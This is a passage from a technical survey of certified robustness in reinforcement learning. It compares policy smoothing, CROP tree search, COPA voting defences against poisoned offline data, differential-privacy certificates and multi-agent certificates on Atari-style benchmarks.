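Wu and colleagues list another weakness of CROP-GRe. Their proof assumes that the attacker fixes all the perturbations before the game starts, so the attack only shifts the Gaussian noise. A real attacker can watch the policy's actions, which reveal something about the noise just drawn, and choose the next perturbation accordingly. The sum of noise and perturbation then no longer follows a shifted Gaussian distribution.

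Kumar and colleagues solved this problem in 2021 for a method called policy smoothing, whose policy is the same as CROP-GRe's. Their attacker has one ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode and may react to everything that happens. Suppose that the policy reaches some score with probability p when there is no attacker. Under any attack within the budget, the probability is still at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac B\sigma\Big).$$

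If the policy wins 95% of its games without an attacker, it wins at least 74% when B = σ and at least 36% when B = 2σ.

The proof has two main steps. The first shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because one of the random choices must be at least as harmful as the average. The second considers the worst possible game and replaces the attacker's perturbations one at a time, starting from the end. This leaves an attacker who uses the entire budget on one pixel of the first observation and does just as much damage. The calculation for that attacker involves only one Gaussian variable.

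This result also makes CROP-GRe's bounds valid against attackers who react. An attacker who can use up to ε at each of H steps stays within a total budget of B = ε√H, and putting this budget into Kumar and colleagues' formula gives exactly the percentile bound above. The less useful bound on the average also holds, since it is looser than the one the formula gives.

### Where policy smoothing works

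Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on CartPole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. For games with many possible scores, they applied the formula to every score and combined the results into a bound on the average reward. In CartPole and one-point Pong, the guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under attack.

The certificate gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong to 21 points, because its formula must also hold for games in which one perturbation at the start affects every later reward. In Pong, losing a point has almost no effect on the next one, so an attacker needs to perturb each point separately.

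It takes √21 (about 4.6) times the budget to attack 21 points as hard as one. Keeping the guarantee would require increasing σ by the same factor, but the policy cannot tolerate that much noise.

The formula cannot be improved without using knowledge of the game. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a one-step game in which the policy wins only if the first pixel, after noise, is below a threshold. Shifting that pixel by B lowers the probability of winning to exactly the guaranteed value.

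The bound may still be far too low for ordinary games. An attack on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the certificate allows, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

### A bound from convex optimisation

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* bounds the average reward directly, by finding how low it could be under any probability distribution of games close enough to the one without an attacker. Closeness is measured by a *divergence*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The attacker's budget determines the largest divergence an attack can cause.

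Searching over all such distributions is impossible, but the problem has an equivalent form with only two unknown numbers. The program plays 1,000 noisy games to find good values for them, then plays another 10,000 to compute the bound. A poor choice of the two numbers lowers the bound but keeps it valid.

The method gave higher bounds than policy smoothing, especially on Freeway, and the advantage shrank as σ grew. It can also handle other kinds of attack, such as one that changes a limited number of the policy's actions.

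The improvement is puzzling because the formula of Kumar and colleagues is already the best possible for each score. Their one-step game can be extended to many scores by making the reward depend gradually on the first pixel. A single perturbation then lowers the probability of every score to its guaranteed value. Therefore, no method that uses only total rewards can beat policy smoothing if both are given the exact distribution.

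If both proofs are right, the gain must come from how the methods allow for sampling error. Such gains can be large. If a policy wins all 10,000 test games and the attacker's budget is 2σ, the general-purpose margin that policy smoothing uses for games with many possible scores guarantees a win probability of only 55% at 99% confidence, while an exact calculation for wins and losses guarantees 90%. Freeway is one of the games for which policy smoothing used the general-purpose margin.

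The paper also says that the certificates of Wu and colleagues are valid only against attackers who do not react to the game. This was fair to say of CROP-GRe's proof but not of the search, which covers attackers who react.

### Training for larger certificates

Wang and colleagues changed the training instead of the certificate. Their method, CAMP, widens the gap between the Q-values of the two best actions, and they measured its effect with policy smoothing.

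CAMP's largest gain was in a version of CartPole where the policy sees the last five observations. At σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the guaranteed reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, compared with training on noisy observations alone. CAMP was also clearly better in Highway. Its gains in one-point Pong, Freeway and BankHeist were smaller, and training for Pong and Freeway took about twice as long.

CAMP does not eliminate near-ties. Over 10,000 games of CartPole, Wang and colleagues found that the smallest gap between the two best actions was zero for the other training methods and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. These gaps are for single observations, so the averages that CROP uses could be further apart. But if the averages were this close, 10,000 samples would almost certainly be too few to separate them, and a CROP search would have to follow both actions.

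It is therefore uncertain how much CAMP would help the search. Wider gaps at most states improve a bound on the average reward, but a single bad state can still worsen the result of a worst-case search.

### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on the attacker and the environment.

| | CROP search | CROP-GRe median | Policy smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's limit | ε at every step | ε at every step | B for the whole episode |
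| What it guarantees | Reward from one starting state | Median reward | Average reward or chance of reaching a score |
| Environment | Deterministic, can return to earlier positions | May be random | May be random |
| Actions | A few discrete ones | Any | Any |
| Network evaluations per decision | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

If the attacker can perturb every frame, the search is usually the only method that gives a useful guarantee beyond very small ε. Over 200 steps, a limit of 1.2 per step gives a total budget of about 17. At σ = 0.75 this is more than 22σ, but policy smoothing gives almost no guarantee beyond 3σ or 4σ.

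The search also covers an attacker with one budget for the whole episode, because an attacker limited to a total perturbation of 1.2 can't exceed 1.2 at any step. But the search doesn't account for how quickly the budget runs out, so the bound may be much too low for this attacker.

Policy smoothing suits tasks with randomness, continuous actions or too many steps to search, if the attacker's total budget is small. It also takes far less computation to run, because the policy evaluates its network once per decision. It works best when the outcome depends on a few linked decisions, as in a single point of Pong, and worst in long games of nearly independent rounds.

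An operator who uses policy smoothing can also compute the convex-optimisation bound from the same kind of noisy games and report the higher bound. The operator must then divide the allowed chance of error between the two bounds, which lowers each slightly.

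## Can the same search handle poisoned training data or several agents?

The only input the tree search takes from the certification method is the attack size at which each action becomes possible in each state. The same search can therefore handle poisoned training data if a program can compute these sizes for that kind of attack. *COPA* computes them by counting votes among separately trained policies. A later method applies a similar search to teams of agents, but its guarantee has several gaps.

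### Splitting the data and voting

*COPA* deals with *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a program learns only from a fixed set of recorded games, or trajectories. The perturbation size is now the *poisoning size* K, the number of trajectories an attacker adds or removes. Replacing a trajectory counts as 2, because it removes one and adds another.

Before training, the program splits the data into u parts. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory. For Atari games, the rule sums the pixel values in all the frames and takes the remainder after dividing by u. The program then trains one *subpolicy* on each part. During play, every subpolicy votes for an action, and the program takes the action with the most votes. If actions tie, it takes the one that comes first in a fixed order.

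Adding or removing a trajectory changes only one part of the data, so K changes affect at most K subpolicies. Cutting the data into consecutive blocks would not work, because one trajectory inserted at the start would shift all the others and could change every part. Training on an unchanged part must also always produce the same subpolicy, so the operator has to fix the random seed.

### How many poisoned trajectories a vote tolerates

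In the worst case, every affected subpolicy switches its vote from the winner to the strongest rival, and each switch reduces the margin by 2. Let n_a be the number of votes for the winner a, and let 1[b < a] be 1 if b beats a in a tie and 0 otherwise. After K switches, a still wins against b if

$$n_a-K\;\ge\;n_b+K+\mathbf 1[b<a].$$

The vote therefore tolerates a poisoning size of

$$\bar K=\Big\lfloor\tfrac12\big(n_a-\max_{b\ne a}(n_b+\mathbf 1[b<a])\big)\Big\rfloor.$$

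Suppose 20 subpolicies cast 10 votes for moving up, 9 for staying put and 1 for moving down, with ties broken in that order. The threshold is ⌊1/2⌋ = 0, and switching one vote from moving up to staying put is enough to make staying put win by 10 to 9.

Moving up has 10 votes, staying put has 9, and moving down has 1. To make down win, the attacker has to use the same budget to bring both rivals below it. Five switches from up to down would put down ahead of up, 6 votes to 5, but staying put would still win with 9. Comparing down with up alone would therefore wrongly suggest that down can win at K = 5.

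The exact condition follows from counting. K switches can raise action a to n_a + K votes at most. Any rival with more votes than that, or with the same number and priority in a tie, has to lose the excess. Theorem 4 of *COPA* keeps an action if the total excess fits within the budget:

$$\Gamma_K=\Big\{a:\sum_b\max\{n_b-n_a-K+\mathbf 1[b<a],\,0\}\le K\Big\}.$$

For moving down, this gives the following.

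| K | Votes for down | Votes up must lose | Votes staying put must lose | Total | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 | No |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |

The critical sizes at this state are therefore 1 for staying put and 7 for moving down.

*COPA* proves that this set is as small as possible by showing that, for every action in it, some poisoned dataset and training algorithm make the policy choose that action. The proof uses an algorithm that lets a single planted trajectory with an enormous reward determine the policy's action. Real algorithms are probably harder to manipulate. In the Freeway experiments with 50 parts, each subpolicy was trained on about 2,400 trajectories, so one poisoned trajectory might not change any of its votes.

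### COPA-Search

COPA-Search works like CROP-LoRe, with K in place of ε. At K = 0, the tree contains only the game the policy plays after training on clean data.

The critical values are whole numbers because K counts trajectories. Once K reaches u, the number of subpolicies, the attacker may control every subpolicy and all actions are possible. A search with 50 subpolicies therefore has at most 50 critical values above zero, however long the game is, though the tree can still grow exponentially.

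The guarantee is deterministic because the program counts the votes exactly instead of estimating averages from random noise, so no sampling error adds up over the states. The environment must still be deterministic. For random environments, *COPA* suggests sampling the possible next states, which would make the guarantee probabilistic again.

The printed pseudocode misses some actions. At each state, it queues only the actions that become possible at the next critical size and never returns to queue the rest. In the 20-vote example, it would queue "stay put" at K = 1 but never queue "move down" at K = 7, so the bound could be too high from K = 7 onwards. Queuing every action with its own critical size, as CROP-LoRe does, fixes this.

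Even with exact sets at every state, the reward bound can be lower than the true worst case. Suppose three subpolicies choose between A and B over three steps. Subpolicies 1 and 2 vote for A at the first step, 2 and 3 at the second, and 1 and 3 at the third. Corrupting one subpolicy can change any two of these decisions but not all three. The search still includes the game with B at all three steps when K = 1, because it checks each step separately. *COPA* describes its reward certificate for this kind of vote as tight, but the proof covers only one state at a time.

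### Voting over several steps

Subpolicies tend to disagree at difficult moments, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong. A narrow vote is easy to overturn, so *COPA* also tries adding up the votes from the last W steps.

In one of its examples, six subpolicies split 3–3 at the latest step. The tie rule picks the first action, and a single poisoned trajectory can change the result. But over the last seven steps, the votes are 36 to 6, a margin of 30. A corrupted subpolicy can switch at most its seven votes, which reduces the margin by at most 14, so the policy tolerates a poisoning size of 2.

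The exact calculation accounts for how each subpolicy has already voted. Suppose that three subpolicies each vote four times for the winner and once for the rival over five steps, so the winner leads by 9 votes, 12 to 3. Each subpolicy has already given one vote to the rival, so changing its other four votes can shift the lead by only 8, and the threshold is 1. Assuming that every subpolicy can shift the lead by 10 would give a threshold of 0.

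Finding the actions an attacker could make the policy choose is much harder. In a single-step vote, it does not matter which of a rival's supporters the attacker corrupts, but when the vote covers several steps, one subpolicy may have voted for three different rivals and another for only one. The attacker needs K subpolicies whose corruption defeats all the rivals at once.

*COPA* proves that computing the smallest possible-action set is then NP-complete. The proof uses the *set cover* problem, which asks whether some K of a given collection of sets together contain every element of a list. It translates this problem into a vote:

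1. Each element becomes an action, and the attacker wants a further action, the target, to win.
2. Each set becomes a subpolicy that votes at least once for every element in the set.
3. Extra subpolicies, each voting for one element, bring the total for every element to exactly KW.

Corrupting K subpolicies gives the target at most KW votes, and the target loses ties. It can win only if every element loses at least one vote, which happens when the sets of the corrupted subpolicies cover the whole list. Corrupting one of the extra subpolicies doesn't help, because corrupting a subpolicy whose set contains the same element would do at least as well. A fast method for finding the smallest possible-action set would therefore solve set cover too.

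The search avoids this problem by using a larger set of actions. It compares an action with each rival separately, and lets the attacker pick the K most useful subpolicies for each comparison. The set may include actions that no attack can cause, but it includes every action that an attack can cause, so the reward bound stays valid. For small K, a program could instead try every group of K subpolicies. With 50 subpolicies, there are 19,600 groups of three but about 10 billion groups of ten.

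A third version chooses, at each step, the window length with the largest average margin. An attacker can therefore also target the choice of window length. In the example with six subpolicies, corrupting two can make the policy switch to a one-step window, so the threshold falls from 2 to 1. Nobody knows whether an efficient method can find the smallest possible-action set for this version.

### Results on Freeway, Breakout and Highway

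The table shows averages for 50 subpolicies trained with DQN. The Atari games lasted up to 1,000 steps and the Highway games 30.

| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, one-step vote | 16.8 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Threshold, four-step vote | 17.2 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Clean reward, ordinary DQN | 12.0 | 97.6 | 28.9 |
| Clean reward, one-step vote | 11.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 |
| Clean reward, four-step vote | 11.7 | 15.0 | 13.4 |

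With 50 subpolicies, no threshold can exceed 25, so the Freeway subpolicies were close to unanimous at most steps. Voting over four steps helped slightly on Freeway, where the right move is nearly always forward, but made play much worse in Breakout and Highway, which require quick changes of action. In Highway, the action changed on 56% of steps with the one-step vote and on only 26% with the four-step vote. It is less clear how much splitting the data hurts performance. The one-step vote scored much lower than the ordinary DQN on Breakout, but the ordinary DQN's scores had a standard deviation of 117 over 20 games.

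For the reward bounds, *COPA* searched 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and all 30 of Highway. Without poisoning, the one-step vote earned 4, 2 and 28.3 over those steps. Its reward bound withstood more poisoning on Freeway than on the other two games. Using 50 parts instead of 30 generally raised the bounds. QR-DQN and C51, two training methods that estimate the whole distribution of future reward, nearly always did better than DQN.

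Counting votes takes less time than smoothing. Running 50 subpolicies with the variable window took 79 seconds for a Freeway game of up to 1,000 steps, whereas Wu and colleagues needed at least 2 seconds to smooth a single state.

The tolerated attacks are tiny compared with the datasets. The highest threshold on Freeway is about 0.02% of its 121,892 trajectories. This limit depends on how many parts the dataset is split into, so adding data does not directly raise it. Using more parts raises the limit but leaves each subpolicy less data to learn from.

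### Adding noise to the training instead

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both the split and the search by using *differential privacy*, a technique developed to hide whether a dataset contains a particular person's record. The training program limits how much any one trajectory can contribute to an update and adds random noise to every update.

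Changing r trajectories can then raise the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^λ, plus a small allowance β. The number λ grows with r. If the total reward lies between 0 and b, and training on clean data leads to an average reward of J, training on poisoned data leads to an average of at least

$$e^{-\lambda}(J-b\beta).$$

At λ = 0.69, for instance, the guarantee is about half the clean reward. Liu and colleagues get higher bounds from Rényi differential privacy, a related measure of privacy. They estimate J by training 50 policies and playing ten games with each.

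This bound covers full-length Atari games, random environments and continuous actions, none of which COPA-Search could handle. But it is an average over the training noise, so a single trained policy could do worse, and it holds with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty.

Liu and colleagues report that their policies keep at least half of their reward on Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. However, the datasets differ greatly in size. Liu and colleagues used 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is about 70 of them, while 0.008% of the Freeway data in *COPA* is about 10. The improvement is therefore about sevenfold in the number of poisoned trajectories, although the ratio of the percentages is about 900.

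The comparison of individual actions is more informative because the policies compared have similar clean rewards. The average number of trajectories tolerated rose from 10.1 to 58.7 on Freeway, but only from 6.6 to 7.6 on Breakout.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) is a more theoretical study of poisoning. It characterises when an attacker can succeed by altering the recorded rewards, in problems whose rewards and transitions have a linear form.

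### Several agents, several chances of error

In a cooperating team, each agent acts on its own observation and all share one reward. An attack on one agent can disrupt the others. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* describes how one agent's wrong move blocks a neighbour until the whole team jams.

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent a smoothed policy that takes the action chosen most often across noisy copies of the agent's observation. It computes each agent's certified radius with CROP's formula, but replaces the rescaled averages with confidence bounds on how often the top two actions are chosen. The team's certified radius is the smallest of its agents' radii.

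Each agent's certificate adds another chance of error. If each certificate is wrong with probability α, the chance that at least one of N certificates is wrong is at most Nα. With α = 0.01 and four agents, this bound is 4% for each state. A game of 200 steps involves 800 certificates, and the bound exceeds 100%.

As with one agent, dividing α by the number of certificates would restore a joint guarantee. Mu and colleagues consider this too conservative and use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead. For each agent, they test whether the most frequent action is chosen at least half the time. The test's p-value is the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if the action's true share were just below half.

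The procedure sorts the p-values of N agents from lowest to highest and compares the k-th with a limit of kα/N. It finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and certifies the k agents with the lowest p-values. Suppose four agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2, and α is 0.05. The limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the procedure certifies the first three agents. Dividing α equally would set a limit of 0.0125 for all four, and only two would pass.

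The procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong certificates among those issued. If a program applied it to a whole game and issued 700 certificates at α = 0.05, about 35 could be wrong. That may be acceptable for an average over many states, but one wrong certificate can make a reward bound fail. Mu and colleagues also apply the procedure to each state separately, so errors still accumulate over the game.

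Passing the test shows that the top action has a majority, so the radius is above zero, but it doesn't show that the radius is as large as the computed value. The team radius is also the minimum over only the agents that passed, so a smaller perturbation might still change what the other agents do.

### Weighting agents by importance

Some agents' actions hardly affect the team. Mu and colleagues measure an agent's importance as the Q-value of the team's joint action minus the average Q-value when that agent's action varies and the others stay the same:

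$$I_n=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a'}P_n(a')\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf a_{-n},a')\big).$$

Here P_n(a′) is the probability that agent n chooses a′ under noise, and **a**₋ₙ stands for the other agents' actions. The program multiplies each agent's p-value by I_n before the test.

This weighting makes sense as a way to save work, but with it the usual guarantee on the false discovery rate no longer applies. An agent with I_n = 0 passes regardless of its votes, and I_n can even be negative. The size of I_n also depends on the units of the reward, so multiplying all rewards by 100 could change which agents pass.

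### A tree search for the team

The team search follows one action for each agent that passes a test on its weighted p-value, and the two most frequent actions for each agent that fails. If all four agents in a team fail, the state has 2⁴ = 16 branches. The search returns the lowest total reward it finds and a single perturbation size, which is the smallest radius at any state it explored. It prunes branches as CROP-LoRe does, so it also requires nonnegative rewards.

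For an agent with two candidate actions, the algorithm computes the radius within which those two actions together keep more than half of the choices. If the agent has three or more actions in total, the pair needs more than two thirds to guarantee that one of them wins. For example, if the shares under attack are 30%, 30% and 40%, the pair has 60% but the third action wins. The search can also miss games when an attacker changes the action of an agent that passed only because of its low importance. The result is therefore closer to an estimate than to a proven lower bound.

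Mu and colleagues ran tests on two-agent Checkers and four-agent Switch, with 10,000 noise samples and α = 0.01. They trained the agents with either VDN, which adds up the agents' Q-values, or QMIX, which combines them through a network.

| Team | σ | Perturbation size | Computed bound | Reward under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 0.1 | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 0.1 | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
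| VDN, Switch | 0.03 | 0.015 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| VDN, Switch | 0.1 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch | 0.1 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

No attack pushed the reward below the computed bound, which is reassuring, but PGD may not find the games that the search leaves out. The perturbation size reported for VDN on Switch at σ = 0.06 is 0.284, about ten times the neighbouring values and probably a misprint for 0.0284.

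VDN achieved higher rewards than QMIX but usually had smaller radii. In Checkers, one VDN agent was much more robust than the other. Mu and colleagues suggest that with VDN, one agent can end up with a simple strategy once its partner has learned a useful one.

A single-agent version run on Freeway also gave higher bounds than CROP. Voting probably explains part of the gain, but the bounds also leave out any action that none of the 10,000 noisy copies chose, and a large enough perturbation could still make the policy choose such an action. If the most common action has 60% of the choices, the samples can rule out an unseen action only for perturbations up to about 1.8σ.

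### Other work on teams

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) gives a different certificate, which covers attacks on the messages that agents send one another. It assumes that an attacker controls the messages from fewer than (N − 1)/2 of the N agents. The receiving agent combines the decisions it would make from many random subsets of the messages. As with poisoned trajectories, the defence assumes a limit on how many sources are corrupt, but not on how much each one changes.

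*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* instead treats the attack as a game against an opponent whose goal the team does not know, and looks for an equilibrium. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues study multi-agent learning from recorded games and each agent's preferences between them when an attacker may have poisoned a fixed share of the records. Their analysis assumes the game has a linear structure, which the deep networks in the Atari experiments do not require.
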